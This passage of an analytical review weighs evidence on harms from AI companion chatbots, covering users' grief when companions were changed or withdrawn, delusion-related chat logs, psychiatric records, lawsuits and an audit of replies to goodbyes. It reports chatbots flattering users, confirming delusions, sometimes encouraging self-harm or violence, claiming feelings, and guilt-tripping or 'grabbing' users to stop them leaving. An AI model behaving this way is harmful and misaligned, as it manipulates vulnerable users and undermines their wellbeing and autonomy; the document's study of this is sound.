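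The chatbot's side is just as hard to interpret. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, and according to *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the donated files don't include the instructions behind them. If a character is jealous and controlling, the user may have been manipulated, or may have asked for a character who behaves that way.

### What happens outside the chat

A transcript can show that someone wrote about losing interest in their friends, but not whether they saw those friends less. Nguyen and colleagues found only one sign of a user struggling to stop. They acknowledge that compulsive use is hard to detect in a transcript, because a person who tries to quit and fails may never mention it to the chatbot. Their label for divorce requires that the chatbot contributed to the end of a marriage, which can't be established from one partner's messages.

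How often someone talks to a chatbot can mislead researchers who don't know who started the conversations. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes 27,218 messages from ten people who used a companion app with daily streaks and mini-games. The companion wrote first on 217 of the 430 days with any activity, and the user on 207. Daily use of such an app may therefore reflect its prompting as much as the user's attachment. Ten people are far too few to show how common this is, and a short screenshot usually can't show who wrote first that day.

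Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking other people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm, and journalists had confirmed some of the events that users described in their chats. Most donated chats have no such check. One of the 12 users in Nguyen and colleagues' harm cases returned to a flirtatious character after a break but never replied when the character offered to share a theory. The transcript doesn't show why, and the user might have been bored, upset or interrupted.

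## What happens when a companion changes or shuts down

Researchers can better judge how much users would miss a companion when a company suddenly changes or withdraws it than from chat histories while it is still available. Such an event is a natural experiment because many users lose something at the same time, whatever else is going on in their lives. The loss isn't randomly assigned, but users don't choose it either. Someone who deletes an app may already have lost interest in it, whereas someone who grieves when the company takes it away was probably already attached to it.

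### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play, which it had sold to subscribers, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that users called them "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

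In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after 3 February. They used one language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and another to identify its main emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 and positive posts from 24 to 60, but many of the positive posts were jokes at the chatbot's expense, tips for getting round the filter or fond memories of the old companion.

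The share of posts that were negative rose by an average of 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by four around another Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons rule out the time of year and a general dislike of updates as explanations, but the rise could still reflect a change in who was posting. Activity on the forums grew from about 93 posts a day to 374, and contented users had little reason to join in. The 3,784 people who posted over the two months are only about 0.15 per cent of the 2.5 million active users that De Freitas gives for Replika.

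Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, while posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Much of the anger was plainly about paying for something and not getting it, though people who wanted their money back may also have missed a partner. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the model had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 connected it to the complete loss of the writer's Replika. The automatic labels therefore exaggerate the sadness, though many people did describe a loss.

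### The closure of Soulmate

Some Replika users moved to a rival app called Soulmate, which shut down in September 2023. In *Deletion, Departure, Death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Syracuse University's School of Information Studies, where Banks works, reports that a few were only disappointed and others were deeply distraught.

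Because they knew about the closure in advance, many users discussed it with their companions. Most tried to save the companion's personality and recreate it on another app. According to Futurism, one man asked his companion, Sam, a list of questions and used the answers to build an imitation elsewhere. Another user asked her companion whether she should do the same, and it told her not to. She held her own mourning ritual the day before the closure.

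Users' responses to the closure depended partly on what they thought the companion was. According to Lai's (2026) summary of the study in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users who saw the persona as portable tried to "reincarnate" it, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate grieved for an irrevocable death. Banks had no comparison group, and people who felt nothing about the closure were unlikely to volunteer, so the study can't show what share of Soulmate's users grieved. It does show that some people experience the end of an app as a bereavement even when nobody has rejected them. The Replika case is less clear on this point because the companion stayed and rejected its user.

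### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, which could still be several hundred thousand people.

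Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, at the height of the protest. Two researchers read all of them. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 per cent did both. Roughly two-thirds expressed neither. One user wrote of a companion who lived in ChatGPT, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described losing a working partner in a creative business.

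Many people objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (27.7 per cent against 14.9), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. Lai connects this to reactance, people's tendency to resist losing a freedom. Reactance complicates the natural experiment, because people can value a thing more than they did before when its loss is imposed on them. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people may dramatise their feelings when they post for an audience.

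*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on a much larger collection that covers the whole dispute, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so the six-month reprieve hadn't ended the dispute. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7 per cent cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Other reasons were its way of talking (30.6 per cent), users' rights (29.3 per cent) and the lack of an adequate substitute (28.2 per cent). A post could count under two reasons.

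Relationship reasons account for about 15 per cent of all the posts clear enough to classify. A small OpenAI model classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only the reasons, using one human reader and 200 posts. On the relationship category, the reader's agreement with the majority of five models was 0.62 after correcting for chance, so the percentages are approximate.

Few #keep4o users talked about moving elsewhere, whereas most of the Soulmate users tried to. Lai suggests that people saw GPT-4o's character as inseparable from OpenAI's model, which left protest as the only option. Another, simpler explanation is that users could press OpenAI to reverse its decision, as it did in August, whereas Soulmate no longer existed. Some GPT-4o versions remained available to software developers after February. But OpenAI removed the one that tracked ChatGPT's later GPT-4o on 17 February, so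 a determined user could rebuild a companion only on an older version.

### Replika and ChatGPT compared

De Freitas and colleagues later studied both updates in a paper for *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026). It reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forums. About 20 per cent of the Replika posts expressing the loss of an attachment, and about 15 per cent of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

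The larger rise among Replika users fits the idea that companion apps produce closer bonds, since annoyance at a worse product would give them no particular reason to react more strongly. But the two events differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and mostly changed the chatbot's tone, while Replika abruptly removed a sexual feature that people had paid for. The size of the Replika rise is also uncertain, because the daily counts in the 2024 version imply a starting level of about 25 per cent, not 13.

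De Freitas reports that in both groups, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version. Attachment theory predicts this, but the study measured both attachment and mental health from the same posts. Someone in despair may write about the chatbot as a lost love, and the words "depressed" and "suicide" in a post can't replace a clinical assessment.

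### Rules that end companionship

Some companion services are now ending because of regulation. In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued rules that forbid chatbot providers from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. Sixth Tone reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped their companion features on 15 July, when the rules took effect. Qwen's features ended that day. Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, but users doubted that the characters would be the same there.

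Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 RedNote posts about the transition and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users who had saved their conversations often found that the records alone did not bring back shared memories or the companion's familiar manner. Some argued that one service had not needed to close if another kept running under the same rules, while others replied that the services had different functions and safeguards. Comparing the different notice periods could show whether a warning softens the loss, but Yuan and colleagues chose their posts for depth and did not measure how distressed people were.

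Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and the lawsuit that followed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls the ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Their posts show that some teenagers were very upset, but not how many, for how long, or whether those teenagers then slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to an app with fewer safeguards. A good way to find out would be to compare 17- and 18-year-old users over the months after the ban, because the two groups are much alike and only the younger one lost access. The comparison would work only if enough of the 17-year-olds had given their real age.

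In autumn 2026 Character.AI's adult users faced losing access too. On 12 October the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, which included lawsuits by families (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Seven weeks later, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The platform is to keep running, but users have little idea who will control their companions, as the buyer is a "mystery company" (Dent, *Character.AI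 reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, 2026).

### Is it grief or disappointment?

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether people mourn a companion or are just disappointed to lose a good product. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing seven things, including their Replika, a pet, a favourite app and a favourite brand. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, second only to the pet at 75, and 47 for the brand. Expected disappointment was almost the same for Replika and the favourite app, at about 75. So these users distinguished the two feelings, and mourning set Replika apart from other products. They were probably unusually devoted, since Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit them through the company's official forums.

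In two further experiments, the researchers randomly assigned users of various companion apps to imagine different updates.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 320 users | No change | 8 |
| | No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| | Companion becomes cold and rejecting | 51 |
| | Companion becomes cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| 302 users | No change | 14 |
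| | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| | Companion can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds at once | 40 |

The last row is the most informative because participants expected to mourn the old version even though they agreed that the new one was technically more capable. An ordinary decline in quality can't explain that. With a companion app, though, the relationship is much of what people are paying for, so the distinction between losing a partner and getting a worse product is partly artificial. The distinction is clearer with ChatGPT, where one person may lose a confidant and another a good editor.

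Participants were randomly assigned, so the imagined update caused the difference in these answers. Real users may not feel the same, because people often misjudge how they will react to a loss. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial avoided this problem by asking about sadness when real conversations ended.

In the experiment, the option to go back reduced expected mourning but did not remove it. On the forums, the prospect of a return could make things worse. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that users who thought a change was reversible got caught in repeated attempts to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed more at peace. The two findings are compatible, since participants in the experiment were promised a way back and the forum users could only hope for one.

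### What grief doesn't show

The forum posts, the Soulmate answers and the experiments together are strong evidence that some users are attached to their companions, at least in the sense that they suffer when they lose them. They don't show that the attachment was bad for anyone. People in the Replika survey expected to mourn a pet even more, and that kind of grief isn't usually taken as evidence that pets harm their owners. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. But he sees a danger in how it exposes them to whatever the company does next.

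To find out whether the bond itself had been harmful, researchers would have to follow users for months after they lost a companion and compare them with similar users who kept theirs. If those who lost a companion did much worse at first but later did better than the others, the companion may have been holding them back. Posts collected for a few weeks around an update can't be used to test this, and users who recover are likely to stop posting.

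Users' grief over a changed or discontinued chatbot does not show that the company manipulated them. Replika made its companions colder after a regulator objected to the risk to children, and OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Both companies caused distress by making a chatbot less inviting. Either might have used unfair methods to build the attachment, but users' farewells can't establish that, because someone the app had pressured into staying could write the same message as someone it had simply helped through a bad year.

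## Cases of severe harm: chat logs, court filings and clinical notes

After long conversations with chatbots, some people have become delusional, gone into psychiatric hospitals or died by suicide. Researchers learn about these cases from chat logs that users or their families hand over, psychiatric records and lawsuits. All three sources start with people who have already come to harm, so they can show in detail how a case developed but not how often such cases happen.

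Journalists often call the delusional cases "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognised diagnosis. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The reports about chatbots mostly concern delusions, such as the belief that the chatbot is conscious or that the user has made a great scientific discovery.

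### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Jared Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed at length whether the AI was sentient. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters.

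The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels, for things that users and chatbots did. A language model then read every message, together with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. Most codes were counted as present at a score of 7 or higher. The codes about self-harm and violence needed at least a 9, because the researchers wanted fewer false alarms.

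To check the model, people labelled 560 messages without seeing its labels. For each code, they read ten messages that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. The model's labels matched those of the majority of readers 77.9 per cent of the time. After correcting for chance, this agreement was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the readers themselves. Agreement varied a lot between codes, and was barely better than chance, at 0.08, for messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

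Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones, even with the stricter cut-off. The other 26 codes had no such complete check, so their percentages are approximate. The researchers couldn't tell from the flagged messages how many others the model had missed, for example because a user wrote about suicide in euphemisms.

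The model found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. The paper elsewhere gives the share as more than 70 per cent, perhaps because that figure averages across users and so gives less weight to those with very long histories. Six codes count as sycophancy, and some are much milder than others. The chatbots summarised what the user had just said in 36.3 per cent of their messages, which therapists also do and which ELIZA imitated in the 1960s. They attributed great significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent, for example by saying that a remark was the kind of insight that becomes a business worth billions. Such praise is more worrying than summarising when a user is starting to believe they have a special mission.

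Chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of theirs. Every user expressed friendship or love for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. Some devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next. The researchers thought that fear of a company erasing this supposedly conscious being seemed to feed some users' delusions about AI developers. Many people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o also feared losing a particular character, so the fear alone does not indicate delusion.

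These percentages have no comparison group because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. Their study therefore can't show whether chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users. If GPT-4o wrote this way to most of its users, its flattery might have been harmful only to a vulnerable few. If it flattered these users far more, something in the conversations probably prompted it. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same codes to equally long conversations with people who came to no harm.

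### Why long conversations and declarations of love go together

Conversations tended to go on longer after either side expressed love or friendship. After a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. This could suggest that declarations of love keep people talking.

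The calculation by Moore and colleagues can't establish that romantic messages make conversations longer, because it compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through a conversation. A message halfway through a 200-message chat has 100 messages after it, compared with ten in a 20-message chat. The result therefore mostly reflects whether romantic messages appear in long conversations, whatever made those conversations long. If people rarely declare their love before the thirtieth message, declarations will appear mostly in conversations that have already lasted a while. A lonely user with a free evening may also be more likely both to talk for hours and to become romantic.

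In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These figures don't establish who began the romantic exchange. The user may have been answering a declaration that the chatbot had made a minute earlier, and once such an exchange is under way, each side's messages will predict the other's. The researchers describe their results as correlations and say that romance and claims of sentience could either promote very heavy use or result from it.

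The logs contain stronger evidence about how chatbots responded to people in danger. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in about two-thirds of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half. They encouraged or assisted self-harm in about a tenth. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence against others in only about a sixth of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17 per cent and a third. Acknowledging someone's pain can be good practice, and clinicians do it, but encouraging self-harm or violence is a serious failure even if it is rare.

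One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The log records what the chatbot wrote, but it cannot show whether a better reply would have saved the user.

### What psychiatrists find in their records

Psychiatric records include patients who would not send their chats to a researcher. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Olsen and colleagues searched the records of psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The records covered 53,974 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. For 38 of them (0.07 per cent), chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for their mental illness.

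Eleven of the 38 patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The same search found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to talk through their problems. Clinicians are probably more likely to write down something that worries them, so the similar counts don't mean that harm and benefit are about equally common.

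The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three people read the notes and judged that 28 patients had psychosis linked to chatbot use, and that another 17 had used chatbots without any apparent effect on their illness. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had ever talked to a chatbot.

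This last group matters because people have long built new technology into their delusions. In 1919, a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A patient who believes an AI is watching them may therefore have got the idea from the news.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients searched | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
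| What counted as a case | Any possible harm to mental health | Psychosis linked to chatbot use |
| Cases | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Cases with delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The two rates for delusions or psychosis are fairly close, given how different the health systems are. Both are probably too low, because neither team could count patients who never mentioned a chatbot or whose doctor didn't record it. Still, they fit the view of psychiatrist John Torous, who says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the expected wave of patients has not arrived.

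According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 61 per cent of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-related psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29 per cent of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Another possibility is that first-episode patients tend to be younger and use chatbots more anyway.

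In 64 per cent of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms. In 21 per cent, it was the object of the delusion. It rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms. These judgements are based on notes that doctors wrote for other purposes, and on a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. A doctor who first meets a patient during a crisis may also struggle to tell whether the odd beliefs or the long conversations came first.

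Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that connection. More than half of the study period came after the release, many more people were using chatbots by then, and from 2025 doctors were reading about "AI psychosis" and had a reason to ask patients about chatbot use. The researchers also found only 15 of the 28 patients through the word "ChatGPT", so some of the others may have used a different product.

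Reports on single patients give more detail, but the cases rarely have a simple explanation. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe, while using a chatbot, that she was in contact with her dead brother. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone. A chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had cold symptoms and a mild fever and had not slept for a week, so doctors had to look for a physical illness too.

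In a third case, the patient had a manic psychosis brought on by drugs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) concludes that the chatbot was one of several things that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, but not the main cause. It seems realistic that a chatbot could do harm in this way, by confirming a delusion that began for another reason and giving advice that conflicts with the doctors' recommendations.

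### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits can uncover evidence that researchers have no power to demand, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the best-known case against a companion app in October 2024, when she sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Garcia alleged that long and deeply intimate conversations with chatbots on its platform had led her son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life at 14.

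The companies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing among other things that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge did not accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims go ahead. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused Sewell's death. Garcia and the companies then settled, so no court will decide in this case whether attachment to a chatbot contributed to his death, and much of the evidence may never become public.

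*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general-purpose assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and that the chatbot drew Adam away from people who could have helped him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

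Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still become the only one a teenager confides in. The chat log could show how often ChatGPT recommended help, but not what Adam would have done if the chatbot had been colder or had ended the conversations.

Many similar suits have followed. In one, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California courts are handling many of the organisation's earlier cases together. The growing number of suits doesn't measure how common the harm is, because it also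 depends on publicity and on lawyers looking for clients.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They also make claims about medical advice, children's data and AI agents that acted against their users' wishes.

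The states argue that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, keep them talking and make them dependent. OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The suits are at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the evidence. Since the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, a court could find that the company misled parents without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

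OpenAI has acknowledged some of what the plaintiffs say about sycophancy. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 and said that the update had been too sycophantic and could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. But it did not admit that it had intended this, so the states would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to show that it knowingly encouraged dependence.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages that allowed this. The document is evidence of what Meta permitted, but not of how often its chatbots had such conversations or how they affected the children.

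### Would it have happened anyway?

In 2021 a young British man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that his Replika chatbot companion had reinforced his claim to be an assassin and encouraged his plan, according to Harvard Gazette. This well-documented case shows that a companion app can encourage a user to attempt a killing. The chat logs of the 19 users likewise leave little doubt that chatbots sometimes confirm delusions and that some people act on them.

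It is much harder to show that a person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would talk to it about their new beliefs, and some would leave logs much like those that Moore and colleagues read.

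By the same arithmetic, a lack of obvious cases isn't reassuring. If ChatGPT raised the risk by just 1 per cent, it would cause 2,250 additional episodes a year, but these would be spread across thousands of hospitals and no psychiatrist would notice the difference. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, is therefore right to conclude that current evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

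Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm either. A patient who goes into hospital may lose access to their phone, but they also start medication, sleep regularly and get away from problems at home. Better evidence could come from comparing people who have just had a first episode with similar people who haven't, using dated chat logs from the months before. If the patients had used chatbots more before their first symptoms, that would point to an effect, although early symptoms are easy to miss.

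### What regulators have demanded

Regulators could collect some of the missing data. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The commission can publish what it learns, but this may take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

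Moore and colleagues note that in December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter may change what companies do, but it doesn't oblige them to publish anything.

Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in 2023 and fined the app's maker €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no adequate age checks. These official findings concern privacy and don't establish that the app harmed anyone's mental health. An earlier draft of China's 2026 rules on emotional dependence proposed yearly safety tests and audits for services with more than a million users. The results could be informative if they became public.

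California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will be the first regular public figures of this kind, but a company's total could rise because more users were in crisis or because its software got better at detecting them.

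## Pressure to stay when users say goodbye

Several US states accuse OpenAI of trying to keep users talking. A long conversation is poor evidence of this, because the user may be enjoying it. The chatbot's reply to a goodbye is more useful, because the user has said they want to stop and researchers can see whether the chatbot tries to keep them talking.

Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied these moments in a 2025 working paper, which Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) summarises. They began with logs from three apps, where users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of real conversations. In the rest, users presumably just closed the app. Users said goodbye much more often after longer conversations, more than half the time on some apps. A company that earns more the longer people stay can therefore tell when some of its most talkative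 users are about to leave.

### What six apps replied

The researchers then tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer companions or characters to chat with, while Flourish focuses on mental health and wellness. GPT-4o played the user and made small talk until the app had replied four times. The researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

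| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Claiming that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out: hinting at something worth staying for | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 15.5% |
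| Acting as if the user can't leave without permission | Grabbing the user's arm and saying "No, you're not going" | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3.2% |

The tactics' shares add up to 107 per cent, presumably because some replies combined two tactics. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59.0 per cent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57.0 per cent, Replika to 31.0 per cent, Character.AI to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. None of Flourish's 200 replies were manipulative.

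The researchers' best-known claim, that apps manipulated users in 37 per cent of 1,200 "real farewells", needs two corrections. The apps were real, but a language model wrote the users' messages and the goodbyes came from a list. Harvard Gazette makes the same mistake when it describes these as conversations in which users announced that they were leaving. The 37.4 per cent figure is also an average of five apps that excludes Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, 374 were manipulative, or 31 per cent. A later summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), no longer calls the farewells real but still gives the rate as over one-third.

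The researchers had a model play the user, which probably affected the results less than it would in most tests because they only counted replies to a stock goodbye. But every conversation started with a new account or a fresh chat, so the audit only tested how the apps respond to a newcomer after a few minutes. An app might respond quite differently to someone who has used it for a year. Most conversations end without a goodbye. If the 37 per cent applied to the three apps whose logs the researchers read, users would get a reply pressuring them to stay in about 4 to 9 of every 100 conversations.

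The two readers applied the labels almost identically, but not every label necessarily amounts to manipulation. A polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" Even without counting the replies about leaving too soon, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five companion apps used another tactic, so about a quarter seems a safer estimate of the share of manipulative replies from these apps than 37 per cent.

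### Testing the replies on people

To test whether the replies work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults recruited online and paid $3 each. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and imitated the style of companion apps. They then saw a pop-up message saying that the required time was over, and had to choose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. One was a friendly goodbye, for the control group, and the other five each used one of the tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave by clicking a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

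| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 10 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 11 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 14 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17 |

All five tactics tested kept people chatting longer than the friendly goodbye did, and the differences were statistically significant. The Harvard Gazette reports this for all six tactics, but the experiment did not test ignoring the goodbye.

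The researchers report up to 14 times more messages. That figure describes the size of the increase, and the average after the "one more thing" hook was nearly 16 times the control group's. Both numbers are large mainly because the control group wrote almost nothing. Its average was 0.23 messages, so at least three-quarters of the group must have left without sending another message. On average, the hook added about 3.4 messages, totalling 15 words, and kept users for 82 more seconds. The other tactics added between 26 and 47 seconds.

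An extra 82 seconds hardly matters on one evening, but every night for a year it would add up to more than eight hours. The experiment can't show whether the tactic would still work the tenth time. Someone who stays for "one more thing" and hears nothing interesting may well stop responding to it.

The comparison also makes the tactics look more effective. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while the other replies all invite an answer, and users have to write back to learn what the "one more thing" is. A harmless question about someone's plans for the evening might also have kept people talking. The researchers could have added a group who got such a question, to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

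Participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job. The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't mention this beforehand, so money is unlikely to have kept participants there.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

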